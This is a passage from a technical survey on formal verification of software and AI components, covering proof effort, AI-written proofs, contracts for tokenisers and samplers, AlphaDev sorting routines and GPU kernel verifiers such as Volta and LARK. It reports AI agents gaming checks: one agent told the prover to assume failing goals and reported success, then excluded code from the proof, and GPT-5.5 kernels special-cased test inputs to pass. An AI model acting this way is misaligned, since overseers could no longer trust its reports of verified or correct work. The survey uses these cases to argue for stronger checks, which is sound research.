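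The backward calculation assumes that nothing else changes the state between two instructions, and concurrency breaks that assumption. Two threads of ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, so a practical proof needs rules about which threads may change shared memory and when. At the same summit, Riverside Research presented a multicore prototype of seL4, a verified operating-system kernel. The prototype avoids much of the problem by running the kernel on only one core, but the plan for verifying it is still preliminary.

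### Proof effort and code size

The best-known effort figures come from seL4, whose original proof took about 20 person-years according to Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification*. CompCert, a verified C compiler, took about three person-years, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). The projects in the table below proved different properties with different tools, so their figures give only a rough sense of scale.

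| Verified code | Code size | Proof text | Reported effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | 8,700 lines of C, about 600 of assembly | About 200,000 lines | About 20 person-years |
| CompCert | Not given | 42,000 lines | About 3 person-years |
| AVR X25519 library | 3,966 instructions, plus C code | 485 annotations for the assembly | About ten weeks |
| s2n-bignum inverse routine | 1,033 instructions | 2,303 lines | Not given |
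| liblzma's `lzma_decode` | 338 lines of C | 183,268 lines | 1,595 AI agent sessions over 70 days |

Lines of source code can be a misleading measure of how hard code is to verify. In liblzma, the main proof of `lzma_decode` and the pieces split off from it come to 101,854 lines, or about 300 per line of C. The proof of a related function, `lzma2_decode`, has 47 lines per line of C. The difference comes from macros, which are abbreviations that the compiler expands. After expansion, `lzma_decode` contains 2,717 statements and `lzma2_decode` contains 120, and each proof has about 38 lines per statement.

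One macro, which saves the decoder's state and returns, appears 32 times in the expanded code, and the proof has to establish the function's whole postcondition each time. By contrast, `lzma2_decode` leaves most of its work to another function, so its proof can rely on that function's contract. In planning a proof, the number of places where a contract can hide detail may therefore matter more than the length of the source.

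### AI-written proofs in 2026

Results for AI-written proofs vary widely, partly because some tests let the model use a proof checker and others don't. *S2N-BIGNUM-BENCH* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) turns the s2n-bignum proofs into 2,284 separate problems. 859 of them require a proof that a routine is functionally correct, and the rest concern machine words, program states and other supporting facts. The model receives a statement but no existing proof, and HOL Light checks its answer within a time limit. The benchmark rejects answers that use HOL Light's placeholder for a missing proof or add axioms.

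In the first test, OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex had one attempt at each problem and couldn't use HOL Light to test and correct its proof. It solved 4.4% of the problems at medium effort and 5.3% at high effort, but none of the 859 functional-correctness problems. About two-thirds of its answers failed even the syntax check. The test is a useful baseline for writing such proofs unaided, but it gives little evidence of what an agent could do with access to HOL Light.

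To prove theorems about seL4, models have had to learn the project's proof style. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gives an example in which two reasoning models identified the seL4 setting but misused `wp`, the project's command for weakest-precondition reasoning. The paper's system combines a specially trained model with Isabelle's automation, and proved up to 77.6% of the theorems in one seL4 benchmark.

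Zhang and colleagues trained a much smaller model, with about 7 billion weights, and tested it on 660 other seL4 theorems. It proved 51.7% of them with up to 256 attempts each, and 37.1% with five. However, it received the definitions and lemmas that the human proofs used, so it did not have to find them. It did worse on the theorems that connect the C code to the specification, proving 13 of 46.

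Agents that can run the proof checker and revise their work have gone much further. Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler*, used Anthropic's Claude Code to verify one stage of a compiler. Shlyakhtun and colleagues report that this produced about 7,800 lines of proof in 96 hours, with high-level human guidance. In July, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) introduced Aria, an agent that proved all 4,257 lemmas in the four core modules of Iris, a separation logic for concurrent programs. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas in a verification of Rust's standard libraries, including locks for shared data. People had already written the lemma statements, but Aria needed no human help with the proofs.

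The liblzma project shows that agents can also handle production code that nobody designed for verification. The team split the proof of `lzma_decode` into files so that several agents could work in parallel, and an orchestrating agent rechecked their progress. The proof was repetitive, with about 42% of the lines in the separated pieces in blocks repeated word for word across several proofs, and one argument appearing 63 times. There is no human-only version to compare it with, so the project does not show how much labour the agents saved.

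Philipp offers a rough comparison of the human time needed. Agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, a subset of the language Ada whose verifier uses Why3 and SMT solvers, and proved 49,280 goals. For one encryption scheme, FrodoKEM, a person supervised the agents for about six hours, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable implementation and proof. This suggests that using agents reduced human time by a factor of about 40, or 20 after allowing for review and preparation. This is a single comparison, and the FrodoKEM proof rules out run-time errors such as overflow but does not show that the encryption is correct. The agents did prove functional correctness for some simpler components, including X25519.

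When proofs take less work, code is also easier to change. Tweag (2026) lists proof maintenance as one of the biggest burdens of formal proof, because a small change to a data type can require repairs across many proofs. Agents can now make many of these repairs.

### What cheaper proofs leave to people

An agent can prove that code meets a contract that omits something important. In Philipp's project, an agent's code for SSH, a protocol for secure remote login, combined two pieces of data in the wrong order when deriving encryption keys. Every goal was proved because no contract specified the order. The error appeared only when the program exchanged encrypted messages with an independent implementation.

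Agents may also weaken the claim being proved. In the same project, one agent told the prover to assume the failing goals, then reported success. After Philipp forbade this, the agent excluded pieces of code from the proof instead. The liblzma team did not let its proving agents alter contracts. When one agent found that a loop invariant allowed a state the program could never reach, it had to stop and propose a correction. A person approved the change, and agents then repaired the affected proofs.

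The liblzma team also tested its mathematical description of the decoder against recorded runs of the C program, which led to six corrections before the corresponding proofs began. Such tests are worth doing even when proofs take little effort, because they can expose a wrong description before anyone proves code against it.

These proofs also rely on a trusted base of things assumed to be correct. The liblzma proof assumes that the functions for allocating and freeing memory meet their contracts. It also covers a version of the source in which the team had rewritten constructs that its tool didn't support, so applying the result to the released library requires showing that the two versions are equivalent. Philipp's proofs cover the Ada source, so they still depend on an unverified compiler. For seL4, engineers are extending a toolchain that proves the compiled kernel matches its C code,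 which removes the compiler from the trusted base.

### What a proof about object code covers

Object code is the machine code that an assembler or compiler produces. A proof about object code removes the need to trust the compiler for the bytes the proof covers, but a finished program contains many other bytes. An unusually detailed example comes from Jolt, a16z crypto's software for proving that a computation was done correctly. Jolt's field kernels are short processor routines that add, subtract and multiply modulo p = 2^128 − C, where C is 1780711455 in the main case. a16z crypto's *Formal verification of field kernels* explains how HOL Light proves these routines correct for all inputs from 0 to p − 1.

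The proof fixes the exact instruction bytes, including the register numbers they encode. To connect the proof to the Rust program, Jolt's developers compile small inspection functions and compare their bytes with the proved ones. On ARM and on Linux x86-64, the complete functions match. On x86-64 macOS, the compiler adds a few instructions around the arithmetic. The check requires these to have an exact form, but the theorem does not cover them.

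In normal use, the compiler copies the arithmetic into whichever function needs it. The proof does not cover the code around each copy, which has to put the inputs in the right registers and must not rely on a register that the arithmetic overwrites. Jolt's developers declare which registers the arithmetic uses and changes, and trust the Rust compiler to follow these declarations. On x86-64, they have not yet proved that the arithmetic preserves every input register they declare unchanged.

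Other arithmetic in Jolt bypasses the proved multiplication routine. To add many numbers quickly, the program splits each one into eight 16-bit pieces and adds each piece to its own signed 32-bit counter. Each piece is less than 2^16 and a counter overflows at 2^31, so at most 2^31 / 2^16 = 32,768 additions of the same sign are safe. The calling code must stay within this limit, because release builds do not check for overflow in the main loop. a16z crypto tests these operations but has not proved them correct.

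Even with a complete proof of all the arithmetic, someone would still have to check that the final application uses the proved code. Jolt's production path for this arithmetic is set up to compile that code, but nobody has yet inspected the resulting binary.

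## Deciding whether an AI component can be verified this way

Before choosing a proof method, verifiers have to decide whether a component suits deductive verification. The four assumptions behind the subtraction proof lead to four questions about the component.

1. What has to stay the same for the proof to remain valid? For a matrix routine, it is the code. For a property of an image classifier's decisions, it is the code and every weight.
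2. Is there an exact model of everything the contract mentions? Bytes and integers are easy, and floating-point numbers need their rounding rules. A braking distance depends on the road, which no model describes exactly.
3. Could someone write the contract without reading the code?
4. What should be true halfway through? In a loop that adds up products, the running total should equal the sum of the products so far. Nobody can supply a similar assertion for the fortieth weighted sum in a trained layer.

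| Component | Must stay fixed | Exact model? | Independent contract? | Assertions partway? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integer matrix multiplication | Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Verify |
| Quantisation routine | Code | Yes, with rounding rules | Yes | Yes | Verify |
| Tokeniser | Code | Yes | Yes | Yes | Verify |
| Top-k sampler | Code | Yes, except for the source of randomness | Yes | Yes | Verify |
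| Grammar mask | Code | Yes | Yes, from the grammar | Yes | Verify |
| Safety interlock | Code | Of the code, not the sensors | Yes | Yes | Verify, and list what it assumes about the sensors |
| Small trained controller | Code and weights | Of the network, not the machine it steers | For simple limits | No | Try, with the weights frozen |
| Image classifier | Code and weights | Of the network, not the scene | For narrow properties only | No | Verify the code; use other tools for the weights |
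| Language model | Code and weights | In principle, but enormous | No | No | Verify the code that runs it, not its behaviour |

### Reasons for the verdicts

A quantisation routine saves memory and time by replacing each number x with a small integer q. Typically it divides x by a step size s, rounds, and clips the result to between −128 and 127. Its contract can require s·q to be within s/2 of x whenever x lies between −128s and 127s, with a small allowance for floating-point error. If s is 0.1, then 0.234 becomes 2, which represents 0.2, while 20 is out of range and becomes 127, which represents 12.7. A proof can show that the routine meets its contract for every x, but not that the network still gives good answers after rounding, because that depends on the weights.

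A tokeniser splits text into the numbered pieces that a language model works with. The first clause of its contract can require that joining the pieces gives back the original text. A tokeniser that split everything into single bytes would also satisfy this clause, so a second one has to define which split is correct. If both clauses take the vocabulary as an input, the proof still holds when the vocabulary changes.

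A grammar mask forces a language model's output into a given format, such as valid JSON. Before each step, it rules out every token (a piece of text) that could not lead to a valid result. *ChopChop* (2025) gives two properties that could serve as the mask's contract. The mask is sound if every string it lets the model produce satisfies the constraint, and complete if the model can still produce every string that does. The assertion during generation is that the text so far can be continued into a valid string. Proving these properties would be useful because *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) found that existing tools often crash or give incorrect outputs.

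A safety interlock is a simple piece of code that can override a more complicated system. For a robot arm, the contract might be that the commanded speed never exceeds 0.25 metres per second while the sensor reports a person within two metres. The interlock can meet this contract whatever speed the trained controller outputs, but the contract doesn't cover whether the sensor detects the person.

The controller may also have a usable contract, for example that a steering angle stays within 30 degrees for every permitted input. Once the weights are frozen, the network is a program with fixed constants, and a solver can try to prove the property. But the solver has to analyse the whole network at once, because there are no assertions to divide it into blocks. An image classifier has the same problem with many more weights, and engineers also have no definition of a pedestrian to verify it against.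 They can still state local robustness, the property that the classifier's decision stays the same for all small changes to one image. For a language model, nobody can yet write down what a truthful or helpful answer is for every prompt.

### A contract for top-k selection

A top-k sampler keeps the k highest-scoring candidates for the next token and picks one of them at random. The contract for the selection is that the k returned scores are the k largest. In full, it reads as follows:

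- Precondition: the list has n scores, k is between 1 and n, and no score is NaN, the "not a number" value that floating-point arithmetic gives for operations such as 0/0.
- Postcondition: the routine returns k different positions in the list, and no score at any other position is greater than a score at a returned position.

The k positions have to be different, since otherwise a routine could return the best one k times. NaN has to be excluded because every comparison with it is false. It would seem to tie with both 2 and 7, so "largest" would no longer have a clear meaning.

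The contract may also allow more than one correct answer. If the scores are 2, 7, 7 and 5 and k is 1, the routine may return either 7. Users who need the same choice every time must add that to the contract, or their code may come to depend on whichever 7 the routine happens to return. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* (2022) reports that a couple of thousand tests at Google relied on such unspecified behaviour in C++ sorting and selection functions. Fixing them all took about a year.

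The random choice needs its own contract. If the routine receives its random number as an argument, the rest is an ordinary calculation. Even then, a proof about the source code would not have revealed the compiler fault that made Anthropic's top-k operation return wrong results in 2025.

### An 8-bit dot product

An integer matrix multiplication consists of many dot products, each of which multiplies K inputs by K weights and adds the results. If both are signed bytes, they range from −128 to 127, and the largest possible product is (−128) × (−128) = 16,384. The loop therefore has a simple invariant: after i products, the running total lies between −16,384·i and 16,384·i. A signed 32-bit register can hold values up to 2,147,483,647, which gives

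```
131,071 × 16,384  =  2,147,467,264     fits
131,072 × 16,384  =  2,147,483,648     too large by 1
```

The sum cannot overflow when K is at most 131,071. Two products can overflow a signed 16-bit register, because 2 × 16,384 = 32,768 and the register's maximum is 32,767. The invariant covers every partial sum as well as the final result, as *A2Q* (2023) also requires.

This proof holds for every possible set of weights, because it assumes only that each weight is a signed byte. Training can't invalidate it.

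Knowing the weights allows a tighter bound. No input exceeds 128 in magnitude, so the total cannot exceed 128 times the sum of the weights' absolute values. If that sum is at most 255, a 16-bit register is enough, however many weights there are. For unsigned inputs from 0 to 255, the same argument limits the sum to 128. *A2Q+* (2024) proves a bound that raises this limit to 256 if the weights add up to zero, because the positive weights then make up only half of the sum. These bounds depend on the weights, so an engineer has to check them again after retraining.

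The 16-bit case is a practical problem. Intel's guide to oneDNN, a library of neural-network routines, describes how the library multiplies signed bytes on some x86 processors. It adds 128 to one input to make it unsigned, multiplies, and later subtracts the excess. In between, the processor adds pairs of products in 16 bits and replaces anything above 32,767 with 32,767, which is known as saturation. Intel's example multiplies (127, 127) by (127, 127):

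```
correct result:     127×127 + 127×127  =  32,258
after adding 128:   255×127 + 255×127  =  64,770,  saturates to 32,767
after subtracting:  32,767 − 128×(127 + 127)  =  255
```

### AlphaDev's sorting routines

Code found by a learned system is still fixed code. *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning* (Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues, 2023) presented AlphaDev, a Google DeepMind system that builds programs one processor instruction at a time. A neural network guides the search, which rewards programs for being correct and fast, but the finished routines contain no neural network. AlphaDev's routines for sorting three, four and five numbers had 17, 28 and 42 instructions, against 18, 28 and 46 for the best human versions.

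During the search, AlphaDev ran each candidate on every possible ordering of its inputs, including ties. Three numbers have 13 orderings: six with all numbers different, six with two equal, and one with all three equal. Four numbers have 75 and five have 541. The routines only copy and compare numbers, so their behaviour depends only on the ordering. Passing 13 tests therefore proves a three-number routine correct for all 2^96 possible triples of 32-bit numbers.

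Reducing the number of tests further is risky. Sorting networks consist entirely of steps that compare two values and swap them if necessary, and a classical theorem guarantees that a network that sorts every sequence of zeros and ones sorts every sequence. Mankowitz and colleagues found that this fails for assembly programs, where comparing and moving are separate instructions. Their 26-instruction counterexample sorts all 16 sequences of four zeros and ones, but it turns (4, 3, 2, 1) into (2, 2, 3, 4). They proved that the theorem holds under an extra condition: on inputs of zeros and ones, whenever a comparison finds two equal values, any move that depends on it must copy that value to a place that already holds it. For seven numbers, this cut the tests from 47,293 to 128.

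The faulty output is in ascending order, so a contract that required only ascending order would accept it. Ullrich and Hack (2024), in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels*, also require each value to occur as often in the output as in the input. But they tested only orderings without ties, arguing that these are enough for programs without constants. A short program in their instruction set shows otherwise. Here s is a spare register that starts at 0:

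```
cmp   r1, r2
cmovl s,  r1      ; if r1 < r2, copy r1 to s
cmovg s,  r2      ; if r1 > r2, copy r2 to s
cmovg r2, r1      ; if r1 > r2, copy r1 to r2
mov   r1, s
```

It sorts (1, 2) and (2, 1) correctly but turns (5, 5) into (0, 5). This means that the tests don't prove their published routines correct, though it doesn't mean that any of them is wrong.

One of AlphaDev's savings depends on a precondition. The last step of its routine for sorting three numbers receives A, B and C after an earlier step has ensured that B ≤ C, so it can compute the smallest value as min(A, B) instead of min(A, B, C), which saves an instruction. Given (2, 3, 1), which breaks the precondition, the step would return (2, 3, 2) and lose the 1. LLVM's standard C++ library adopted the routines and states the precondition in a comment. Its three-number sort meets the precondition by ordering the last two values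 first. The code was still in use in 2024, when Klauser tidied it in *Simplify the implementation of std::sort a bit*.

Mankowitz and colleagues also reported a brute-force proof that no program shorter than 17 instructions can sort three numbers. *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev* (Neri, 2023) soon presented two shorter programs. One has 14 instructions and uses a loop, and the other has 15 and uses a lookup table and instructions that add or subtract with a carry. Ullrich and Hack's search, which allowed only copies, comparisons and conditional moves, found a minimum of 11 instructions. Adding three loads and three stores gives 17, so the original claim seems to hold only for a restricted set of instructions. A claim that no shorter program exists therefore needs an explicit machine model, as a correctness proof does.

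AlphaDev also produced a faster routine for decoding integers in a compact format of up to five bytes. The team checked it on 80 inputs covering common uses. These are only a sample, because five bytes have about 1.1 trillion possible values and decoding depends on the bits themselves, not just their order.

### Common mistakes

It is easy to verify one part of a component and then claim that the whole component is verified. AlphaDev's exhaustive checks covered assembly programs, but the team translated these into C++ for the library, so the checks do not cover the code that users run. *AGDecode* (2026) comes with machine-checked proofs of the main theorems behind its method for constraining a model's output, but the program that implements the method needs a separate proof.

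Even a complete proof that a grammar mask is correct covers only the form of the output. *Decode-Time Grammars* (2026) points out that the mask's guarantees concern what the decoder can emit, not which outputs the model gives high probability. A bank transfer in perfect JSON can still be for the wrong amount. The mask can also make an unlikely answer common, as *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) demonstrates with a format that allows only the strings "a" and "ba". Suppose a model starts with "a" 60% of the time and "b" 40% of the time, follows "b" with "a" only 10% of the time, and always stops after an "a". Without a mask, "ba" makes up 0.04/0.64, or about 6%, of the valid outputs. With the mask, "a" is the only permitted continuation after "b", so the model produces "ba" 40% of the time.

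Another mistake is to write a contract that copies the code. For example, a contract could define oneDNN's multiplication as "add 128, multiply, saturate at 32,767, subtract the excess". The code would meet this contract, and 255 would count as the correct answer to Intel's example. A contract that defines the result as the sum of the products would expose the error. A good check is whether a completely different correct implementation would also meet the contract.

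Finally, a proof is of little use if nobody enforces its precondition at run time. If one side's values stay between −64 and 63, the sum of two products can't exceed 2 × 255 × 64 = 32,640 in magnitude, which fits in 16 bits. But oneAPI's documentation says that one of oneDNN's signed matrix routines doesn't handle overflow, so users must prepare suitable data themselves. They may not notice if they fail to. OpenVINO's *Saturation (overflow) Issue Workaround* says the only way to detect the problem is to compare the model's accuracy on an affected processor and an unaffected one, and look for a difference of more than 1%.

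ONNX Runtime, a program for running trained models, can detect weights outside this range and switch to a safer multiplication, but this fix is off by default, according to SemanticDiff's *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix*. After some models lost accuracy, another change recorded on SemanticDiff added a run-time check that warns of saturation. Checking the weights takes little compute, because they are known when the model loads and need only one pass.

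Small tests can also miss a broken precondition. C++ sorting functions let the caller supply the comparison, which has to follow certain rules, such as never ranking an element before itself. *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* describes comparisons that broke these rules but worked on 30 elements. At 31 elements, the library switched to another algorithm and the program could crash. LLVM's code now checks for the out-of-bounds reads that such comparisons can cause, but only in builds that enable the checks.

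## Verifying a GPU kernel

The AVR routines run one instruction at a time and work on whole numbers. A graphics processor (GPU) computes a matrix product with thousands of threads at once, usually in floating-point arithmetic. A proof therefore has to deal with timing and rounding as well.

### What a GPU adds to the assembly case

When a program launches a kernel, the GPU starts a grid of thread blocks, and each block usually computes one tile of the output. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey and colleagues, 2026) gives typical figures for NVIDIA chips. A block has 128 to 1,024 threads, which the hardware groups into warps of 32. Each thread has its own registers, the threads of a block share 48 to 256 kilobytes of fast memory, and all blocks can use the much larger global memory.

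Threads run independently unless the code synchronises them, usually with a barrier, an instruction at which every thread in a block waits for the others. A data race occurs when two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and no barrier determines which goes first. The result may change from run to run. A race can stay hidden for years because one generation of chips happens to run the threads in a harmless order.

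Tensor cores complicate the machine model. A single tensor-core instruction multiplies two small matrices and adds the result to a third, and all 32 threads of a warp execute it together. Each thread holds a few entries of each matrix in its registers, so the model has to specify which thread holds which entry.

Finally, GPU code changes the order of additions when it divides a sum among threads. In floating-point arithmetic this can change the result. Above 2^24, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are two apart, so adding 1 twice has no effect, while adding 2 does:

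```
(16,777,216 + 1) + 1  =  16,777,216
16,777,216 + (1 + 1)  =  16,777,218
```

A fast kernel and a simple one therefore rarely agree in every bit, and testers have to allow some difference.

### Wrong kernels that passed their tests

Engineers usually test a kernel by comparing its output with that of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, on a few random inputs. Language models now write many kernels, and some of these pass the tests without being correct. KernelBench, a standard set of 250 kernel-writing problems, draws its test inputs from between 0 and 1. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) describes a ReLU kernel by GPT-5.5 that exploited this. The kernel returned the input unchanged if it had the shape used in the test, 4,096 by 393,216, and computed ReLU for any other shape. Because ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, the kernel passed and appeared to run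 374 times faster than PyTorch.

Another GPT-5.5 kernel computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. The formula is correct in exact arithmetic, but it can subtract two large, nearly equal numbers and lose most of the digits. The error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs and reached 0.236 when the inputs were three times larger.

The team retested kernels from seven models on inputs that were scaled up, scaled down or negated. On 35 of the 250 problems, at least one model produced a kernel that passed the standard test but failed a new one. A review of 453 kernels that passed the new tests too and ran faster than PyTorch still found four that exploited the test inputs.

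Tests at a single size miss other mistakes. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) lists typical ones, such as padding the end of a softmax's input with 0 instead of −∞. Softmax sums exponentials, so each padded 0 adds e^0 = 1 to the total. The kernel still passes if the tested length needs no padding.

Such mistakes may be common. In *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Shah (2026) audited 2,638 generated kernels that a public system had accepted as correct. The standard test accepted 1,487 kernels that Shah's stricter tests rejected, and rejected only 14 that the stricter tests accepted.

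### From a parallel run to a formula

A proof that covers every input usually has four steps:

1. Take the reference formula, often a short PyTorch program, as the postcondition.
2. Prove that the kernel has no data races.
3. Use this to replace the parallel run with a sequential one.
4. Prove that the sequential run computes the reference formula.

Softmax is a good example. It turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, by dividing each e^x[i] by the sum of all the exponentials. In a simple version from Driscoll and colleagues, four threads each handle one score. Thread i runs this code, where `buf` is in shared memory:

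```
buf[i] = exp(x[i])
barrier
sum    = buf[0] + buf[1] + buf[2] + buf[3]
y[i]   = buf[i] / sum
```

The barrier divides the run into two phases. The code is race-free if, within each phase, no thread writes to a location that another thread reads or writes. Before the barrier, thread i writes only to `buf[i]`. After it, thread i reads all of `buf` but writes only to `y[i]`. Both phases meet the condition. Without the barrier there would be a single phase, and thread 0 could read `buf[1]` while thread 1 was still writing to it.

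In a race-free phase, neighbouring instructions from different threads can swap places without changing the result. Any interleaving can therefore be rearranged so that thread 0 runs to the barrier, then thread 1, and so on. A proof about this one order covers all the others, so engineers can verify the phase as a sequential program, using the methods for ordinary code. This reordering argument goes back to Lipton's 1975 work on parallel programs.

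### Volta: running two kernels on symbols

Driscoll and colleagues built Volta, a tool that compares a simple kernel with an optimised one. It reads both in PTX, the lowest-level language that NVIDIA documents, and runs them with symbols in place of the input numbers. Volta runs each thread until it reaches a barrier, then moves on to the next thread. For every memory location, it records which threads have read or written it since they last synchronised, and it reports a race if two accesses conflict. At the end, each output is an expression in the input symbols.

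This relies on a theorem called confluence. If two runs of a kernel start in the same state but schedule the threads differently, both can continue to a common state. So if one schedule finishes without a race, every complete schedule gives the same expressions. The team checked the proof in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can happen.

The optimised kernel may use a quite different calculation. FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention step in language models, uses an "online" softmax that keeps a running maximum m and a running sum d:

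```
m = −∞,  d = 0
for each score v:
    new_m = max(m, v)
    d     = d·e^(m − new_m) + e^(v − new_m)
    m     = new_m
y[i] = e^(x[i] − m) / d
```

A person would prove this using the loop invariant that d is the sum of e^(x[j] − m) over the scores seen so far. When the maximum changes, multiplying d by e^(m − new_m) adjusts all the earlier terms to the new maximum. At the end, the numerator and d both contain the factor e^(−m), which cancels.

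Volta doesn't need the invariant, because it knows the number of scores and can unroll the loop. With two scores and M as their maximum, it has to show that

```
e^x0 / (e^x0 + e^x1)  =  e^(x0 − M) / (e^(x0 − M) + e^(x1 − M))
```

Cross-multiplying turns both sides into e^(2·x0 − M) + e^(x0 + x1 − M), so the two outputs are equal.

Driscoll and colleagues proved that a procedure of this kind always gives an answer for a large class of identities. These have the form

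```
p1(x)·e^h1(x) + p2(x)·e^h2(x) + ... + pm(x)·e^hm(x)  =  0
```

where all the p and h are polynomials, and the h are all different and have no constant term. The sum is zero for every x only if every p is the zero polynomial. To see why in the case of one variable, divide the equation by the exponential that eventually grows fastest. As x increases, all the other terms shrink to zero, so the polynomial that is left must tend to zero too. Only the zero polynomial does that. The same argument then applies to the remaining terms. To decide an identity, Volta can therefore expand it, collect the terms with equal exponents and check whether all the coefficients vanish.

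The theorem doesn't cover maxima or exponentials inside other exponentials. Volta simplifies these as far as it can, and in softmax the maximum cancels whatever its value. Volta verified each of the three FlashAttention kernels without causal masking in under three minutes, while Z3, a general-purpose solver, failed to verify any of them, even when given the rule e^x·e^y = e^(x+y) as an axiom.

Volta also took about 46 seconds to verify a convolution kernel that a language model had optimised over 13 rounds. It found races in three of the seven versions of the code in a well-known NVIDIA tutorial on adding numbers in parallel. Those three assume that the threads of a warp run in step, which newer chips don't guarantee.

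Volta accepts only kernels whose addresses and branches don't depend on the input data. This excludes top-k selection, where comparisons between scores determine which elements to swap. Volta also can't handle square roots of data, which rules out equivalence proofs for common normalisation layers.

A Volta result also does not cover rounding, and it relies on an unverified implementation of the decision procedure. In the published experiments, Volta compared only the first block of each kernel, on the assumption that the others behave alike. The convolution has 302,500 output positions in tiles of 128, so the last tile contains only 36, and the check would miss a mistake in handling that tile.

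### LARK: proofs written by agents and checked by Lean

Unrolling a kernel produces very long expressions, which a person would avoid by using induction over the loops. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) uses language-model agents to write such inductive proofs, showing that a kernel matches a PyTorch program. It accepts kernels written in PTX, CUDA or HIP (AMD's counterpart to NVIDIA's CUDA).

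The machine model is a Lean definition that the team fixed before looking at any kernel. Its state contains every thread's registers, each block's shared memory and the global memory, all holding exact numbers. An undefined step, such as reading an empty location, counts as a fault, and a kernel that can fault gets no certificate.

Like the AVR team, Zhang, Nie and colleagues had to ensure that the model matched the chip. They ran each operation on real GPUs with random operands and compared the results with the Lean definitions. The tests exposed an error in the definition of one instruction, which approximates 2^x but was modelled as e^x.

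For each kernel, Lean has to accept three proofs:

- Race freedom: no thread, warp or block writes to a location that another one uses in the same phase. A fixed program generates most of these proofs, and an agent attempts any that it can't.
- Segmentation: an agent rewrites the long list of instructions as loops and blocks, then proves that the two forms do the same thing.
- Equivalence: an agent proves, segment by segment, that the result equals the PyTorch formula.

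The segments have the same purpose as the blocks in the AVR proofs. In one matrix multiplication, each pass of a loop processes 16 columns of the first matrix. After t passes, the running totals should equal the sums of the first 16t products, and an agent can prove this by induction. Without segments, it has to repeat much the same argument at every instruction. On a FlashAttention kernel, a proof without segments used 29% more input tokens overall, but on two shorter kernels the proof without segments used fewer.

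Some of Philipp's agents weakened the claims they were supposed to prove. LARK's agents can't do this, because a fixed definition generates the theorem from the task's list of inputs and outputs. A wrong segmentation or a faulty argument makes the proof fail.

The team tested LARK on kernels for 12 single operations, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, and five fused ones, which combine several operations. Every model received the same kernels. The table shows how many each model proved.

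| Model | Single, PTX (of 12) | Single, CUDA (of 12) | Single, HIP (of 12) | Fused, PTX (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 7 | 6 | 6 | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| GPT-6 Luna | 3 | 3 | 3 | Not tested |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested | 5 |

The proofs used a lot of compute. On PTX, GLM 5.3 read an average of 315 million tokens and wrote 8 million for each single operation it proved. Most of the input was the same conversation, sent again at every turn. Across PTX and CUDA, the cost was about $73 per proved kernel. Opus 5.5 needed only 107 million input tokens for each of the harder fused kernels, so better models may make such proofs cheaper.

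No model could prove the depthwise convolution, and only GLM 5.3 proved the batched matrix multiplication, which it managed only on HIP. The theorems seem to be true, but on PTX and CUDA every model got stuck at the same point. These kernels run long chains of tensor-core steps, and the generated lemmas describe only individual threads, so the agents had to combine them into a statement about whole warps and carry it through 16 loop passes in one kernel and 26 consecutive steps in the other. The HIP version of the batched multiplication avoids this problem because each of its blocks contains just one group of 64 threads. Zhang, Nie and colleagues suggest generating the missing warp-level lemmas automatically.

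A test of whether LARK would accept a faulty kernel used 42 small changes to verified kernels, such as removing a barrier or altering a loop bound. LARK rejected all 42, but a rejection alone is weak evidence of a fault, since LARK also rejects correct kernels that it can't prove correct. In 21 cases, Lean or a fixed check blocked the kernel or a race analysis found a conflict before any equivalence proof. In 18, an agent concluded that the kernel computed the wrong function, and in three, the kernel needed a precondition that the task did not provide.

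### A race in production code

LARK also verified nine of ten kernels from open-source projects, including the language-model servers vLLM and SGLang. It found a race in the tenth, a softmax from llm.c, a project for training language models. In the softmax's last pass, each thread reads `out[min(C − 1, k)]`, where C is the length of the row, and only then checks whether k is less than C. If k is too large, the thread reads the last element of the row, which another thread may be writing at the same time.

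The first thread discards the value, so the race doesn't affect the output and comparing outputs can't reveal it. LARK still rejects the kernel because its rule forbids the conflicting access itself. When the team moved the check before the read, LARK verified the kernel. Finding the race used 9.8 million input tokens, about a tenth of what a proof of this kernel uses.

The nine successful proofs don't quite cover the code that users run, because the team adapted every kernel first. Most changes affected only the form of the code, but eight of the nine verified kernels also compute something different from the originals. For example, some read 64-bit indices as 32-bit ones. A vLLM matrix multiplication for 4-bit weights lost the step that unpacks those weights, although that step is the main reason for having a special kernel.

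LARK's certificates don't cover rounding or overflow, and they don't guarantee that a kernel stays within its allocated memory. The model's memory is unlimited, so a write past the end of an array may not affect anything the theorem covers. The trusted base also includes the PyTorch formula in Lean, which an agent wrote and the team tested against PyTorch but didn't prove correct. It includes the step from race freedom to a sequential run as well, which the team took from the literature, whereas Driscoll and colleagues checked their corresponding theorem in Agda.

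LARK rejects kernels that use 8-bit numbers, atomic operations or the asynchronous instructions of recent NVIDIA chips. Excluding the asynchronous instructions can make a kernel slower. In the test, NVIDIA's own batched matrix multiplication, which uses them, was 1.3 times as fast as the PTX kernel.

### Proofs about 32-bit floating-point numbers

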